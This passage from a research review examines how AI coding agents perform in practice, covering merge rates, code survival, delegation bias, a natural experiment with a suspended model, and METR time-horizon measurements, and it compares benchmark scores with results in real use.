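As output doubled, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it doesn't rule out other downsides.

Growth alone can lower this share. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in one month and later reverts 20 of them, or 2%. If it merges 2,000 changes in the month when it reverts them, those 20 reverts are 1% of that month's changes. At the company in the study, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests.

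Teams also fix many faults without reverting anything, especially when later work depends on the faulty change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, but without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired new AI-written code or old faults. They found that in the two weeks after developers merged one of their AI-written changes, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is somewhat reassuring about obvious faults, but two weeks is too short to catch errors in rarely used features.

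People also have to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, and they were checking less of the code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

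### From commits to releases

More code doesn't translate directly into more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. They matched each new user of the tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access.

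| Output per developer | Estimated multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These are the combined effects of code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as review. They model each stage of production as a combination of AI's output X and human effort H. With equal weights, chosen for illustration, the formula is

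Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If both inputs start at 1 and X doubles, Y rises by 21%. Even with unlimited X, Y rises by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

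The study leaves out enterprise and internal software, which includes many legacy systems. A well-maintained old system may also need few releases. Human bottlenecks could still exist in such software. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can relieve a bottleneck when technical or institutional knowledge doesn't define the process, but in legacy systems it often does.

### Merge rates on GitHub

Open-source projects merge most of the pull requests that agents submit, but the merge rate for any one agent depends heavily on which pull requests a study counts. Three studies selected differently from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) counted only pull requests with a review or comment from someone other than the creator. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) counted only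 pull requests with human comments, in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used Python projects with more than 100 stars, added data up to November 2025, and didn't require a review.

| Agent | Pinna and colleagues | Peralta and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.9% | 71.0% | 90.0% |
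| Cursor | 74.5% | 71.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 71.9% | 61.0% | 75.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 68.0% | 58.7% | 69.4% |
| Devin | 61.6% | 53.6% | 37.8% |

Merge rates also vary with the kind of task. Pinna and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' pull requests for routine chores and 82% for documentation changes, but 66% for new features and bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Agents also receive different mixes of work. Bug fixes were 42% of Copilot's pull requests, while new features were more than half of Claude Code's. When the researchers compared pairs of agents on the same kind of task, only 6 of 64 differences were statistically significant. Five of the six concerned bug fixes, where projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 46% of Devin's.

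Agents still do worse than people at getting pull requests merged. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes one study in which popular projects merged agents' pull requests less often than human ones. In another, the same developers, working in the same projects, had fewer pull requests merged when they used Claude Code than when they didn't.

These merge rates are mostly higher than the acceptance rates in METR's maintainer review, but everyday review may be lighter. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests and in 79% of them found no sign that a reviewer had requested or made a revision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in AI research projects reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap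 disappeared after weighting by contributor.

### Reasons for rejection

Agents' pull requests are often rejected for reasons unrelated to the code. Of 353 rejected pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests. Another 31.2% were duplicates, experiments or abandoned work, or had some other problem with the process. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejections. Reviewers had abandoned 38% of the pull requests, and problems with the code explained 22% of the rejections. In the sample from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejections had no clear explanation.

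The reasons for rejection can change how two agents compare. In Peralta and colleagues' data, projects rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's. But 24% of Devin's inspected rejections were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying the two rates gives clear failures in about 11% of all Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. Counting every unexplained rejection as a failure too would raise the figures to 25% and 24%. Devin's lower merge rate is therefore poor evidence that it wrote worse code.

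### How long agents' code lasts

If agents' code passed review but soon needed replacing, its lines should change sooner than human lines. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) took the lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source projects and tracked them until the end of 2025. They compared agents and people using a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' lines that have not yet been changed are modified, divided by the same rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines go longer before being modified.

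The ratio was 0.83 when every pull request counted equally (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). When every line counted equally, the difference was no longer statistically significant, because a few huge pull requests dominated the result. A single pull request contained about 42% of all Devin's lines.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 projects until May 2026. They found no clear difference in how soon agents' and humans' lines changed, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines were more likely to undergo corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, with a hazard ratio of 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans' lines.

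Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found a similar gap by looking for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed such a repair. When compared within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (1.10 to 2.39). Among agents' pull requests, those with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a repair.

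Other results make the gap less certain. In balanced samples of 2,275 merged pull requests each, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' changes were about as likely as human ones to introduce a bug, or less likely. In a November re-analysis, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. The hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when they classified changes mainly by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither result was statistically significant.

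The same re-analysis tried 88 combinations of reasonable choices about what to count and how. In nearly all of them, code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code. Whether Devin's code seemed to last longer than human code, equally long or less long depended on the choices. There is therefore little evidence that projects soon throw away agents' code. Agents' code plausibly has a modestly higher rate of bug fixes, but this is not settled.

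Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since a line may stay unchanged because it works, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it, which is common in legacy systems. Even when agents' code lasts, people do most of the work on it. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent submitted 69.6% of the repairs to its own pull requests, but those repairs were a small part of all later changes.

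Projects also differ greatly. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines changed sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each increase of 10 percentage points in unreviewed merges was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. The estimates for technical debt and testing were too uncertain to interpret. All the project features together explained only 6% of the variation.

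### Projects before and after adopting AI

Studies of individual changes can miss a gradual decline in the whole codebase. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. It reports that the number of lines added rose by 28.6% on average, but the gain in speed was clear only in the first two months. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely faults rose by 30.3% and code complexity rose by 41.6%, and both increases lasted.

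*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar design for coding agents and separated projects by whether they had already used AI tools.

| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI tools | Earlier AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

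Projects that already used AI gained no measurable speed from agents, but their code became more complex. The researchers adjusted for the amount of code, so growth alone probably doesn't explain the added complexity. Duplication did not clearly rise.

These comparisons depend on the other projects being a good guide to what would have happened without AI. A team might adopt an agent just as it starts an ambitious new feature, and the feature itself would raise both output and complexity. More complex code isn't necessarily harmful, as the results of *SlopCodeBench* suggested, and neither study measured how long later changes took. The tools have also improved since most of this work was done.

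### How developers choose what to delegate

Logs of whole sessions show more of the work that precedes a pull request, which contains only what someone decided to submit. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers agreed to share them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a smaller release of 5,851 sessions. Agents in those sessions made an average of 61 tool calls (such as file edits or commands) per session, and they kept a structured task list in about a fifth of the sessions.

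Users and agents take turns in these sessions, so a developer can add a missing requirement or correct a mistake, which most benchmarks don't allow. Kim and colleagues found that the opening requests are mostly casual commands. But the developers who share their sessions are early adopters, and they decide what to ask for.

Developers choose which tasks to give agents, so those tasks aren't a random sample of their work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' pull requests mostly covered repetitive, well-structured tasks. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Devin had changed its own earlier code, and in 7 of them the change was the next in a series of similar changes. This work suits an agent because a developer can check one example closely and then ask for more of the same. Good tests also make the work safer, as does a colleague who knows the system well enough to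 spot a wrong result.

The projects aren't typical of old software either. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with human ones in 391 Java repositories. The median repository was 1.3 years old and had 28,000 lines of Java and three contributors.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. A team has 100 maintenance tasks and decides which to give to an agent, first with an older model and later with a better one.

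| Kind of task | Tasks | Older model succeeds | Share delegated | Newer model succeeds | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with good tests | 40 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Ordinary | 40 | 50% | 25% | 65% | 75% |
| Depends on unwritten rules | 20 | 10% | 5% | 20% | 40% |

The older model would succeed on 58% of all the tasks, but the team delegates only 43 of them, mostly routine ones, and the model succeeds on 79% of those. If the team also discards half of the failed attempts before anyone else sees them, the record shows 88%. In general, before any attempts are discarded,

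success on delegated tasks − success on all tasks = Cov(d, s) / d̄

where d is the chance that the team delegates a task, s is the agent's chance of success on it, and d̄ is the average of d. The record is too favourable whenever people tend to delegate the tasks that agents do well.

The trend in success rates can mislead too. The newer model would succeed on 68% of all the tasks, 10 points more than the older one. But the team now gives it harder work, so the success rate on delegated tasks falls from 79% with the older model to 74% with the newer one. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's merge rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, even as new features became a larger part of its work. Projects merge new features less often than chores or documentation, so Devin may have improved more than its merge rate suggests.

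A company could measure how well an agent maintains the company's own software by giving it randomly chosen maintenance tickets, including ones that developers would normally keep for themselves. The company would have to count abandoned attempts as failures and follow the merged changes for months.

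## Direct comparisons of benchmark scores with results in use

To test whether benchmark scores predict results in use, researchers need scores and results for the same models, with the same people doing similar work with each model. In June 2026, a US government order cut off all users' access to a high-scoring model, which made such a comparison possible.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

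*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, 80.0% to 69.2%, showed up in developers' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. An export-control directive cut off access from June 12 until July 1, and most Fable 5 users went back to Opus 4.8.

Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that names the model. These lines identified 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days and a control group of 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. The measure of work done was whether a project merged a pull request within seven days. The main estimate comes from the regression

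Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀·Beforeᵢₜ + β₁·Firstᵢₜ + β₂·Returnᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where Yᵢₜ is 1 for a merged pull request that developer i opened on day t and 0 for an unmerged one. αᵢ and γₜ again adjust for the developer and the date. The next three terms apply only to Fable 5 users. They compare the suspension with the two weeks before the release, the first three days of access, and the two weeks after access returned. The effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₂, assuming that the two groups' merge rates would otherwise have moved in parallel.

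Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers with access didn't use the model for everything, and the estimate for pull requests that did use it was 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0). Fable 5 users also didn't slow down without it, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

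Hua then studied ordinary upgrades by comparing the same developers' pull requests in the week before and the week after they switched to a new model.

| Upgrade | SWE-bench Pro scores | Change in merge rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 53.4% to 64.3% | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 64.3% to 69.2% | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 69.2% to 79.2% | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
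| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 79.2% to 89.9% | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 63.2% to 81.3% | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

Together, the data on these five upgrades cover 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The combined change in the merge rate was −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%. The share of pull requests that failed an automated check barely changed. Hua concludes that the benchmark gains did not lead to more finished work.

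### A merge rate with little room to rise

Projects had already merged about 95% of these developers' pull requests in the week before an upgrade. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension analysis, the developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median wait was less than half an hour. A merge in this study therefore shows that the developer was satisfied with the code, not that an independent maintainer accepted it.

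This makes the suspension result hard to interpret. Fable 5 failed 20.0% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, 35% fewer than the older Opus 4.8, which failed 30.8%. During the suspension, about 8% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests went unmerged. If Fable 5 had reduced that share by 35% too, the merge rate would have risen by 2.9 points, almost the same as the estimate of 2.7 points for pull requests that used Fable 5. The data therefore fit a benefit proportional to the benchmark gain about as well as they fit no benefit.

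The upgrades give a more precise estimate. If a new model had cut the unmerged 5% by a quarter, the merge rate would have risen by about 1.3 points, well above the upper limit of 0.2. But many pull requests go unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code. When Peralta and colleagues inspected rejections, they found a clear failure by the agent in only about a third. If better code could affect only that third, the expected rise would be about 0.4 points. That is within the interval of −3.1 to +0.9 points that Hua obtained after subtracting the change among developers who didn't switch.

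Some other outcomes had more room to improve. Before the upgrades, projects merged about 77% of pull requests within an hour, and that share didn't rise. The merge rate among developers with at least one unmerged pull request didn't rise either, although its interval was wide (−6.9 to +4.3). These results are evidence against a large improvement, but they don't rule out a modest one.

### Harder tasks and limits on developers' time

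Developers may give harder tasks to a stronger model, which would hide an improvement. Hua found that the length of descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features changed little after the upgrades. These are crude signs of difficulty, since a one-line bug report can describe an easy fault or a very hard one. When access to Fable 5 returned, only 27% of pull requests from its former users named it. For the first week, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on the model, so they may have saved it for difficult work.

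Hua suspects instead that developers mostly hand over work the older model can already do. If so, SWE-bench Pro might correctly measure an ability that developers seldom use. Hua cites an Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, in which more than half said they could fully hand off at most a fifth of their work.

Slow review by colleagues was a likely bottleneck at the company that doubled its output. It can't explain the result here because so few pull requests had any outside review. But developers still had to think of the tasks, write the requests and check the results. One week is also a short time to learn that a new model can handle larger assignments.

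The records are incomplete too. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. During the suspension, only about 7% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests had any line crediting Claude, and the rest may have involved other agents or none. The study also couldn't measure time saved. It is good evidence that a higher score did not produce a large, immediate increase in merged work, but it doesn't rule out that the higher-scoring models were better.

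### Live experiments on Copilot's inline suggestions

Companies can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning models to users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, a November 2026 report by Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, compares five offline benchmarks with live experiments on 20 candidate models. The models suggest the next edit as a developer types, rather than working as autonomous agents, and the developer can accept or dismiss each suggestion immediately.

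Each experiment randomly assigned users of the code editor VS Code to either a candidate or the system then in use. Most experiments lasted one or two weeks. The teams developed the candidates in two phases, each with its own baseline, and calculated rank correlations for each phase separately.

| Offline measure | Result in live use | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at completing several lines of code | Characters still in place after five minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
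| Score on replayed editing sessions | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score on replayed editing sessions | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |

No correlation was statistically significant after the teams corrected for the number of pairs they tested. Candidates with higher replay scores also had more dismissals, perhaps because they made more suggestions of every kind. The last measure was the most promising. It comes from a benchmark designed to predict live results, which uses a language model to judge each new suggestion based on a developer's response to an earlier one. However, its interval for the second phase still includes zero, running from −0.92 to +0.34.

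With the same model, changing the editor to stop ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form reduced dismissals by 22.4%. A benchmark that tests only the model can't predict this effect.

### Range restriction

A weak correlation among similar candidates doesn't show that a test is useless. Psychologists face this problem with admission tests because they can compare scores with later success only for the applicants who got in. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people admitted.

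Range restriction is the shrinking of a correlation when the sample covers only part of the range of scores. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which the psychologist Robert Thorndike introduced. Solved for the correlation r in the restricted sample, it is

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

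where ρ is the correlation over the full range and u is the standard deviation of scores in the sample divided by that of the full range. If ρ is 0.8 and the sample has a quarter of the full spread, then

r = (0.8 × 0.25) / √(0.36 + 0.04) ≈ 0.32

The correlation falls because the scores vary less, while everything else that affects the outcome varies as much as before. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every score.

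The Copilot candidates were likely to be similar, because many were versions of the same model and, for much of the project, a version had to do well on the offline benchmarks before it reached a live experiment. The teams also stopped four other experiments early, mostly because of clearly bad results, and left them out of the comparison. If the true correlation in such a sample were 0.32, ten experiments would give a statistically significant result only about one time in seven, even without correcting for multiple tests.

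This doesn't establish that the benchmarks would predict well over a wider range, because nobody knows the full-range correlation or how much the selection narrowed the range of scores. For some decisions, the restricted correlation is the relevant one. A company choosing among five leading models, for example, gains little from knowing that the benchmark distinguishes them from a model released three years ago.

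### Different work under the same label

Scores can also fail to predict results because the benchmark's tasks differ from the work a company needs done. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks using three properties of the reference patch:

- Spread describes how widely the change is distributed across files and directories.
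- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by all added and removed lines.
- Centrality combines how many dependencies the affected code has, how often it has recently changed, and how large and complex it is.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these properties, even when both had the same label. For example, FeatBench and FeatureBench both test "feature implementation". In FeatBench, agents modify existing functions, which is closer to most maintenance than the task in FeatureBench, where they restore functionality after its code has been removed.

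The researchers also ran three Claude and three Qwen models on all the tasks, for 14,922 runs in total. Successful runs tended to involve changes that were less spread out and touched less central code. Changes that mixed additions with deletions were more common in failed runs. These patterns held for all six models, but they were modest, and the analysis didn't separate them from other differences between the benchmarks.

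Patches that passed the tests also differed in size. Claude Opus 4.6's passing patches were typically larger than the reference patch on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. Most of Qwen's successful runs changed more than twice as many files as the reference patch. Two agents with the same resolution rate may therefore give a maintainer very different amounts of code to review.

Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that teams calculate the same properties for their own past changes and choose benchmarks with similar profiles. This is a sensible first check, but nobody has yet tested whether scores from a better-matched benchmark predict results more accurately. The profile also omits unclear requirements and specialist knowledge. Because centrality counts recent changes, it could understate the importance of an old payroll module that hasn't been changed in years.

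### Evidence on order

The clearest match between benchmark scores and results in use is for code-review tools. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on 50 pull requests in which experts had identified 136 issues. They also collected about 500,000 pull requests from GitHub and used a language model to determine which of the tools' suggestions developers had acted on.

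For the 11 tools in both datasets, the rank correlation for precision, the share of suggestions that were useful, was 0.69 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.94). For F1, which combines precision with the share of issues found, it was −0.05. Developers fix only the issues they care about, while experts try to list every issue, so what counts as a missed issue differs between the datasets. A benchmark can therefore rank products correctly on one measure but not on another. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work at companies whose tools it ranks.

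Older evidence on models that write code is less favourable. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected developers' preferences between models as they worked in their own editors. Its ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.1 or less with most fixed benchmarks, and 0.62 with another ranking based on human preferences. With about ten models, however, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.6 to +0.7.

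Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* reports that the rankings from Cursor's private benchmark follow live results more closely than those from public benchmarks, but gives no correlation. Cursor also sells its own model, so it has an interest in the ranking. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Cursor's data show that developers accept more of the code from expensive models. This suggests that real differences between models can show up in use, although developers chose the model for each task.

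Large differences in score probably predict which model is more useful. In METR's randomized pilot, for instance, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, which scores nearly 27 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. No study covered here shows that a lead of a few points predicts which coding agent will do better in use.

### Evidence on level

Benchmark scores don't predict the rate of success in use, which can be higher or lower than the score. Opus 4.8 resolved 69.2% of SWE-bench Pro, while developers who used it merged more than 90% of their pull requests, mostly without outside review. In METR's maintainer review, the acceptance rate was far below the test scores. The measured success rate depends on who chooses the tasks and who judges the results, so no single formula can convert benchmark scores into success rates in every setting.

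### Evidence on trend

Code-review tools again provide the best positive evidence. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues had benchmark runs from before and after five abrupt changes in tools' live F1 scores. Benchmark F1 moved in the same direction as live F1 all five times, and in four cases the size of the change was within 3 points of the live change. Benchmark F1 therefore tracked changes in individual tools, even though it failed to rank different tools correctly. This may be because comparing a tool with its own earlier version removes many differences in who uses it and how.

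There is no comparable result for coding agents. The SWE-bench Pro score rose by 36.5 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, but none of the four upgrades detectably raised the merge rate. The rise in scores therefore can't be read as an equal rise in completed work. The merge rate had little room to rise, however, so the comparison can't show how fast the models' usefulness grew.

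## Time horizons and the effect of messy tasks

A time horizon can keep growing as long as evaluators have longer tasks to test, whereas a resolution rate cannot exceed 100%. The horizons forecasters use most come from METR, which measures them mostly on clean, self-contained work.

### From timed attempts to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure with 170 automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

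The calculation has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no usable attempts, its researchers estimate the length.
2. The agent attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.

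The curve is

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 30-minute task is two halvings shorter, so its predicted success rate is σ(1.2), or 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so its predicted rate is 23%. The agent's 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes. In the 2025 results, 80% horizons were likewise four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

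The 80% horizon is calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explained in January that two fitted numbers can't describe the top and bottom of the curve independently, so an agent that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. If the agent in the example improved to a 50% horizon of 150 minutes but its fitted curve flattened to a slope of 0.45, its 80% horizon would fall from 24 minutes to 18, even if it had become no worse at short tasks.

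A model with a two-hour horizon may also complete some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team could therefore get a success rate well above 50% if it knew which tasks the model always completes.

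Across models released from 2019 to early 2025, time horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They doubled every 207 days on average (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

### The messiness analysis of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were cleaner than real work. To estimate how much this mattered, they rated the tasks of a minute or longer on 16 factors that make work messy. The factors include whether:

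- the task is novel
- resources are limited
- a single mistake can spoil the result
- the environment changes while the agent works
- other agents are involved
- the result is hard to score automatically

After allowing for task length, models did worse on messier tasks. The agents' transcripts suggested two reasons: agents often couldn't tell whether a solution was right without tests or other quick feedback, and they rarely looked for information. In one task, agents were told that a file described the programming interface they had to use, but they typically guessed at the interface first and opened the file only after an error.

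The researchers also split the tasks into a cleaner and a messier group and tracked success on each over time. In early 2025, messiness lowered success on these tasks, but success had improved at a similar rate in both groups, with no plateau in the messier one.

That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because the newest models in the analysis were from the generation of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The analysis also covered only a narrow range of messiness. Every task had an automatic score, none involved other autonomous agents, and few limited the agent's resources or punished single mistakes. A factor that hardly varies between tasks can't explain much of the difference in success. Even the messier tasks were far cleaner than, say, changing a live billing system while other teams change the services it depends on.

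### A newcomer's hours and a maintainer's hours

METR warns that its human completion times resemble those of someone with little or no context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Its tasks are designed to need little background, so an insider would have only a small advantage on many of them. Insiders can have a much larger advantage in maintenance work. When Kwa and colleagues had both contractors and maintainers fix issues in one of METR's own repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

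| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Missing weights in a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The comments task was the easiest for a maintainer, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts.

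Dividing every horizon by 5 or 18 would be a mistake, though. The ratios vary threefold, while the extra time is between 64 and 93 minutes in all four cases. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code, which would matter much less on a long task. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours if the ratio were fixed, but nearly 26 hours if the extra time were fixed at 80 minutes. Four issues are too few to show which is closer, especially since three of them took the maintainer the same five minutes and one contractor's fix still needed changes.

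The useful quantity for a developer with years on one system is how long a newcomer would need for the same job. The table below applies the curve from the earlier example, which has an invented slope of 0.6, to two jobs in two systems. A newcomer needs 80 minutes to get oriented in the first system and two working days (16 hours) in the second.

| Developer's own time | Newcomer's orientation | Length for a newcomer | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 27-hour horizon |
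|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80 minutes | 1.5 hours | 56% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 80 minutes | 9.3 hours | 21% | 71% |
| 10 minutes | 16 hours | 16.2 hours | 14% | 61% |
| 8 hours | 16 hours | 24 hours | 10% | 53% |

A ten-minute fix in an obscure system can be harder for an agent than a full day's work in a clear one. This could be one reason AI helped the experienced developers in METR's study least on tasks they knew well.

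The example assumes that agents find code difficult for the same reasons newcomers do. Agents can read files far faster than people, so the 16-hour figure may overstate the difficulty for them when the knowledge they need is somewhere in the code. It may understate the difficulty when only a former colleague knew the rule, because a newcomer would at least think to ask around and an agent might not.

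Even a time horizon measured on the right system wouldn't show how much time an agent saves. According to METR's clarification, converting a horizon into a speedup requires data such as screen recordings of people working with the agent.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this helped only briefly. In March, METR (2026) reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the fitting had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. From May, METR's website described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it couldn't put an upper limit on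 what the model could do.

METR therefore built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.4-fold at the original paper's doubling time of 207 days. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

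Models are weaker on tasks whose results can't be checked quickly. METR's update also tested judgement, in tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

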